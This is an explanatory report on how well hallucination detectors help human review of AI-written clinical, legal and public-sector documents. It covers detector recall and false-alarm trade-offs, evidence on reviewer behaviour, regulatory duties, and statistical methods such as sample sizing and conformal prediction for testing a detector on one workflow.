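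A system can also have the model decline to answer when the detector's score is high. Obeso and colleagues found that when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also removed about half of the correct answers.

The equivalent in a report is to delete each flagged claim. The detector in the example would delete seven correct claims for every wrong one. That is worthwhile only if keeping a false claim does more than seven times as much harm as deleting a true one. This could be true of background detail in a briefing, but a discharge summary that omits a correct medicine may be as dangerous as one that lists a wrong dose.

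If a detector marks passages for a reviewer and each claim takes a minute to check, a reviewer who checks only the flagged claims spends eight minutes for each error found. Checking all 60 claims would take 50 minutes per error. The faster method misses the 30% of errors that the detector doesn't flag.

Bedi and colleagues' detector did better than one correct flag in eight. Their figures imply that 22% to 49% of its flags matched GPT-5's labels, with a recall of 83% to 95%. The detector used GPT-5-mini, so it may share some of GPT-5's mistakes. But it also flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated in a smaller set of documents.

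In one example, the detector flagged six of the 33 sentences in a summary of a heart failure patient's appointment. Two were unsupported, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure. The other four were false alarms, including a sentence about a new prescription. A reviewer could check six sentences quickly, but checking flags for omissions can take much longer. On the three datasets with the longest sources, the omission detector marked 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review.

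**Auditing.** An organisation may want to know how often its system makes mistakes, rather than to correct every document. If the detector flags a share f of all claims, the prevalence should be

p = (f − a) / (r − a).

In the example, f is 11.2%, which gives the correct prevalence of 2%. But if the false positive rate were 11% instead of 10%, the same number of flags would mean a prevalence of only 0.3%, and if it were 9%, a prevalence of 3.6%. When errors are rare, counting flags is therefore a poor way to estimate their prevalence, and people have to check a random sample of documents as well.

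Those random checks also find errors that the detector cannot. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for payment errors, rather than hallucinations, in the main US food-assistance programme. With a weaker detector, 17 jurisdictions met the target error rate when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. With a detector that found every detectable error, the figures were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews therefore helped more than perfecting the detector. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right, so staff might have less time for the extra reviews if a detector raises many false alarms.

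### How well people review without flags

A detector's value also depends on what reviewers would find without it. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. People may therefore find some omissions that LLM judges miss. Reviewers have many failures to find in AI scribes' drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined 565 notes from three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. They used AI models to find and verify the failures, and two clinicians reviewed samples of the results.

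Human review can work well for some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Speech recognition errors are often visible as odd words, unlike a language model's fluent mistakes.

Surveys suggest that reviewing habits vary widely. Among the 141 AI scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% reported correcting nearly all of their notes, and 16% reported correcting 10% or fewer. These self-reports can't show how many errors the doctors missed. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use such tools, points out that published studies mostly measure time saved and workload. These studies do not establish that doctors catch the errors, or even that they review the notes.

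### Whether flags help

In the most relevant experiment, by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of medical summaries, 37 with suspected hallucinations flagged and 38 without flags. They removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences in the reviews with flags, compared with 47% in those without. But in the reviews with flags, they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags probably did not cause the improvement. The clinicians also co-wrote the study, and three people are too few to show how doctors in general would respond.

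The flags for omissions looked more useful. Clinicians marked 60% of the missing facts themselves when they had flags and 50% when they did not, although this difference could be chance. With the system's flags included, 79% of the missing facts came to the reviewer's attention. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups, so the flags did not clearly improve the final text. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so used the flags less.

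Experiments with other readers show that the form of a warning matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept the answer.

| What participants saw | Final answers correct | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
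|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 66% | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 65% | 73% | no clear change | no clear change |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 65% | 67% | 32% | 25% |
| One score for the whole answer | 62% | 66% | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the warnings made participants more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words made participants more likely to agree with the model, and showing a score for each step made them check less. The uncertainty scores came from the model itself and were often too low for wrong answers, so a better detector might have helped. Participants were judging single answers, not reviewing documents in their own field.

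In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A detector that pointed out inconsistencies might have the same effect, though the experiment did not test one. In *HoT* (2025), highlights linking an answer to facts in the question cut the time people needed to check answers by nearly 25%, but also made people more inclined to believe the answers.

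### Whether people check unflagged text less carefully

A reader may assume that text without a flag has passed a check. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns of this with highlighted uncertainty and says the danger is greatest for errors a model repeats in every sample. It recommends that interfaces state clearly that unmarked text is unverified. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of highlights in computer code, found that highlights helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted edits, but cautions that people might move their excessive trust from the code to the highlights.

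Most of the evidence for this loss of vigilance comes from other tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A wrong suggestion influences people more than a missing flag does, so a detector's misses may have a smaller effect.

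There is even less direct evidence about false alarms. Kim and colleagues write that too many false alarms lead radiologists to ignore later warnings, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. The experiments by Bedi, Villavicencio and their colleagues did not vary the share of false flags, so it is unclear how long a reviewer would keep checking flags if seven out of eight were wrong.

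### When an imperfect detector is better than none

Whether a detector helps depends on how many errors the reviewer already finds. Let c be the share of correct flags that the reviewer acts on, and u the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still finds. The share of all errors corrected is then

r × c + (1 − r) × u.

Suppose a hurried reviewer finds 30% of errors without a detector. With the example detector, the reviewer acts on half of the correct flags but pays less attention to the rest of the text, and so finds only 15% of the errors the detector misses. The reviewer still corrects more errors overall, about 40%.

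A careful reviewer might find 80% of the errors without a detector. If this reviewer acts on 90% of the correct flags but finds only 40% of the unflagged errors, down from 80%, the total drops to 75%, which is slightly worse than reviewing without the detector.

Both sides can therefore be right about different workplaces. Without flags, the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' trial removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. That is closer to the hurried reviewer's rate than to the careful one's, so a detector could help. The risk is greatest when an organisation that already checks every claim against its source stops doing so because it has a detector. No experiment described above measures u for people reviewing their own professional documents, so the size of that risk is unknown.

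### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but sets no minimum recall or precision. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer who sees only a detector's flags, without the source or the time to check it, would probably not meet that standard.

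The high-risk category includes systems that help judges research facts and law, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and some medical software. A tool that only drafts memos in a law firm or letters in a council office will usually fall outside it. The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

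The rules for clinical software depend partly on what the tool does. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) explain that tools offering diagnostic or treatment suggestions may count as medical devices in the United States and Europe, but that the route to approval is unclear, as is whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is liable for harm. They also summarise World Health Organization guidance, which calls for testing on representative data before use, human oversight with clearly assigned responsibility, and continuous monitoring with incident reports. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England treats products that summarise consultations as likely medical devices and expects clinicians to review the output.

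Lawyers have the clearest duty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to Hicks, appeals courts now quote the judge's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

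Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might reasonably rely more on a well-tested detector when sorting documents for internal use than when preparing a brief. For a court filing, the lawyer still has to confirm that each cited case exists and supports the argument, even if the detector flagged nothing.

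## How should a detector be tested for one workflow?

An organisation should test a detector on documents its own system wrote in ordinary use, labelled by subject experts. Labelling is the main cost because errors are rare. To estimate a recall near 70% to within 10 points, the experts need about 81 hallucinated claims. If 2% of claims are hallucinated, they would have to label about 4,000 to find that many. Conformal prediction can use these labels to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee holds only while new documents resemble the labelled ones.

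### Documents and labelling rules

Detectors that were almost perfect on injected errors did much worse on natural ones, so the test should use natural errors. The organisation can draw recent reports at random and save the model's unedited version of each. It should also keep the exact source the model received, the model version, the prompt and the settings.

The experts then need written rules about what counts as unsupported, including which inferences the writer may make. *Beyond Literal Summarization* has a scheme for consultation notes that could serve as a starting point:

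| Relation to the source | In the consultation | In the note | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| Inference | Burning stomach pain, takes antacids | Likely peptic ulcer | Supported |
| Addition with no basis | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
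| Contradiction | Denies alcohol | Alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

The family history example arguably belongs in the last row, since the note contradicts the patient. Problems like this are easier to fix if the experts try the rules on a few reports before the real labelling starts. Other workflows need their own rules. For example, a law office has to decide how much inference from a court's opinion to allow in a memo.

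### Two experts

Two experts should label every claim without seeing the detector's scores or each other's labels, and a third should settle their disagreements. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians check 300 sentences this way for OmitEHR, their omission detector. The clinicians disagreed on 57 sentences, and 33 of those disagreements were between the same two labels. When disagreements cluster like that, a labeling rule usually needs rewriting.

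When errors are rare, two experts can agree on nearly all claims but still often disagree about which ones are unsupported. Suppose each expert marks 80 of 4,000 claims as unsupported, and 50 of these are the same claims. Their labels match on 98.5% of claims, but they would match on about 96% if each had picked 80 claims at random. Of the 110 claims that at least one expert marked, both marked only 45%. The organisation should report both the overall agreement and the agreement on marked claims.

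People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this on a medical labelling platform in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They recommend adjusting the share of positive cases among the practice items with known answers, asking labellers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and then correcting those probabilities statistically.

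### How many claims to label

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula from medical testing, where recall is called sensitivity. If r is the expected recall, L the margin of error and p the prevalence, then at 95% confidence

claims to label = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / (L² × p).

With r = 0.7 and L = 0.1, the test needs 81 hallucinated claims. At a prevalence p of 0.02, finding that many takes about 4,050 claims, or 68 reports of 60 claims each. VeriFact's clinicians took about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, two experts who each judged every claim would need about 330 hours in total.

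Even 4,050 is a little low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred items. For a recall near 50%, the tables in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* give 104 positive cases, while the formula gives 96.

Claims from the same report also carry less information than claims from different reports, because a detector that misses one error in a report may miss related ones too. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect,

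1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of relevant claims per report and ρ is the correlation between them. If hallucinations come in threes and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. The experts would then need about 130 hallucinated claims, which means labelling 108 reports.

The effect can be much larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) scored a model on sets of 100 maths problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Many reports on a few patients would be a similarly poor sample. The organisation can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole reports instead of single claims, as the software described in *evalci* (2026) does with grouped items. This still requires a reasonable number of reports. With only ten templates,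 Qiu's 95% intervals from resampling contained the true score just 85% of the time.

### Looking where errors are likely

The experts can label fewer claims if they concentrate on suspicious ones and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose the organisation has 20,000 claims, 400 of them hallucinated. A separate screening tool marks 4,000 claims as suspicious, including 360 of the hallucinated ones. The experts label 1,200 of the marked claims and find 108 hallucinations, then label 800 of the unmarked claims and find 2.

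Each labelled claim in the marked group represents 4,000/1,200, or 3.33, claims, and each one in the unmarked group represents 20. If the detector being tested flagged 80 of the 108 hallucinations and neither of the other two, its uncorrected recall would be 80/110, or 73%. The corrected figure is

(80 × 3.33) / (108 × 3.33 + 2 × 20) = 67%.

These 2,000 labels give about the same margin of error as 4,000 labels from a random sample, if the detector and the screening tool make unrelated mistakes. But the estimate depends heavily on the few errors in the unmarked group. It would have been 74% if the experts had found none there, and 61% if they had found four.

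The screening tool has to be different from the detector being tested. Using the detector's own flags to choose what to label would reduce the number of labels needed by less than 10% in the running example (70% recall, 10% false positives), because most of the uncertainty about recall comes from errors the detector did not flag.

The measured benefit of weighted sampling varies widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated the error rates of ordinary classifiers. To match their precision, a random sample would have needed about nine times as many labels for a classifier that misread 1% of handwritten digits, and 1.65 times as many for a breast cancer classifier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation for a tool that finds passages about wages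 in notes of conversations with firms. In the simulation, weighted sampling reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

### Setting the threshold

The organisation should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data, the calibration set, and measure the detector on the rest. Otherwise the threshold may fit quirks of the test claims, and the measured recall will be too high. The measurement set needs all 81 hallucinated claims, so the organisation has to label more claims for the calibration set.

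All reports about one patient or case should go into the same part of the data split. Qiu first divided the maths templates at random within each difficulty level. Each original question had versions at several levels, so between 28 and 37 of the original questions ended up in both parts.

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of hallucinations on average. For a share of 10%, it works like this:

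1. The detector scores the hallucinated claims in the calibration set. Suppose there are 39.
2. The organisation adds one to that number and takes 10% of the result, which gives 4.
3. It sorts the 39 scores and uses the fourth lowest as the threshold.
4. The detector flags every new claim that scores at or above the threshold.

If the next hallucinated claim is like the 39 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 possible positions among theirs. The detector misses the claim only if its score falls in one of the four lowest positions, which has a 4/40, or 10%, chance of happening. This holds for any detector, however crude its scores.

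The 10% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn. With only 39 hallucinated claims, the true miss rate for one set could easily be from 3% to 21%. In one of Sinha's experiments, the standard deviation of the achieved recall was 1.8 points with a calibration set of 300 and 0.7 points with 1,000. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 300 hallucinated claims would mean labelling 15,000 claims.

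The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak detector can meet it by flagging nearly everything, as Sinha's similarity and entailment scores did on HaluEval.

Bedi and colleagues apply the same idea to whole documents in CARE. They choose the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration documents, R is the share of them with at least one missed hallucination, and α is the highest acceptable share. With 99 documents and α = 0.15, at most 14 may contain a missed hallucination. This version suits a hospital that cares about whether a summary still contains any error after review, and it avoids treating claims in the same document as independent.

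### When the guarantee fails

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new model may make errors that are harder to detect, and a new template may require information that the source rarely contains. In either case, the old scores no longer predict how new errors will score.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that deletes low-scoring claims so that a chosen share of answers contain only true claims. When they calibrated it on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration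 set restored the guarantee, but the method then deleted every claim in many more answers.

Even a change in the model's settings can make a calibration unreliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on difficult multiple-choice questions. They used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. The sets did so when the settings matched those used for calibration. When only the temperature or numerical precision differed, the average fell to 64%, and to 51% with the worst choice of calibration settings.

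A guarantee can also hold overall but fail for one group of patients. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a 90% guarantee that held for about 94% of women but 86% of men, and for 82% of people aged 60 and over. Calibrating each group separately brought them all to 90%, but the system then passed 71% of cases in the oldest group to a clinician, up from 59%.

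Such differences matter more when the mix of documents changes. Suppose a detector finds 95% of hallucinations in cardiology letters and 75% in oncology letters. If three quarters of the hallucinations are in cardiology letters and the rest are in oncology letters, its overall recall is 90%. If the hospital then uses it only in oncology, recall falls to 75%, even though the detector and the oncology letters are the same as before.

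### Combining several scores

Flagging a claim whenever any one of several detectors flags it can raise the false-alarm rate. If four detectors each wrongly flag 10% of correct claims and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag 34%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) uses conformal p-values to control the combined false-alarm rate.

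For each detector, the p-value shows how unusual a score would be for a correct item:

p = (1 + number of correct calibration items scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of correct calibration items).

If 7 of 999 correct items score at least as high as the new one, p is 8/1,000, or 0.008. The method sorts the p-values from the different detectors from lowest to highest and compares each with its own limit. For four detectors and a 10% false positive rate, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.45, the lowest is above its limit, but the second is below 0.024, so the method flags the item. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore get an item flagged, as one very suspicious score can.

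Li and colleagues combined semantic entropy with three other measures of how much sampled answers differ. They used four models and two sets of short questions. The table gives the range of recall across the models at a 10% false positive rate.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Word overlap between samples | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

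The combination was never the worst choice, and on TriviaQA it was the best for three of the four models. On CoQA, a single score always did slightly better, but which one depended on the model. The experiment did not really test the guarantee, because the calibration sets were smaller than the theory requires and the researchers adjusted the limits to reach 10%. The labels came from ROUGE-L, which tends to mark long answers as wrong. All four scores tend to miss errors that a model repeats.

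This method is calibrated on correct items, which are plentiful. A sample of 4,000 claims at 2% prevalence contains about 3,920 correct claims but only 80 hallucinated ones, so false alarms are much easier to control than misses. But the false-alarm limit applies to each claim separately, so false flags still add up in a long report. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking AI agents that run energy networks, instead limits the expected share of flags that are false across all the claims in one step. Its proof assumes that the claims are independent, which the paper calls an idealisation, and claims in one report are not independent either.

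### Cheap rivals and separate results

The detector should beat some very simple methods on the same test claims.

| Rival | How it works | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | Flags every claim | The detector does not separate right from wrong |
| Length | Gives longer claims or reports higher scores | The detector mostly measures length |
| Document type | Flags every claim in the type or section with the most errors | The detector mostly recognises the type of text |
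| Text only | Asks an LLM judge about each claim without showing it the source | The detector responds to style or plausibility, not support |

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of flags, except for the method that flags everything. In the running example, the detector flags 11% of claims and finds 70% of the errors, while flagging the same number of claims at random would find 11% of them. If flagging every dose and date found 60% with as many flags, the detector would add little. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend checking how a detector handles negation.

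The organisation should report recall and false positive rates separately for each document type, length and kind of error, along with the number of claims each rate is based on. *TRIAGE*, a review of clinical AI, notes that papers on diagnostic systems often leave out subgroup results, uncertainty and how the researchers chose the threshold.

Results for each kind of error will be rough. If the 81 hallucinated claims fall evenly into five kinds, each kind has about 16, and the margin of error for a recall of 70% grows to 22 percentage points. If one kind is wrong doses and the detector catches all 16, its true miss rate for doses could still be as high as 21%. If one kind of error is especially dangerous, the organisation should decide before the test to collect about 81 examples of it. Omissions need a separate test, in which the experts list the important facts that each report left out.

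### When to test again

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate a calibration: a new task, new prompts, a different model writing the text, a different checker or new labelling rules. In its experiment, a threshold set on arithmetic problems and used on school word problems gave an error rate of 14.8% instead of the intended 5%. For document work, the list should also include new templates, new groups of patients or clients, and changes to the search step or the model's settings. A supplier may update its model without much notice, so the contract should require the supplier to announce updates.

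Between tests, the organisation can track the share of claims that the detector flags without new labels. A jump from 11% to 15% would justify investigating. But the share can stay steady even if the detector gets much worse. At a prevalence of 2%, if recall fell from 70% to 35%, the share of flagged claims would fall only from 11.2% to 10.5%. The organisation would need new labels to detect this, so experts should keep labelling a small random sample of claims.

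A repeat test of the same size can reliably detect only large changes. With 81 hallucinated claims in each test, a fall in recall from 70% to 50% would be statistically significant about three times in four, but a fall to 60% only about one time in four. Pooling the routine samples over several months would make smaller declines easier to detect, as long as the system had not changed.
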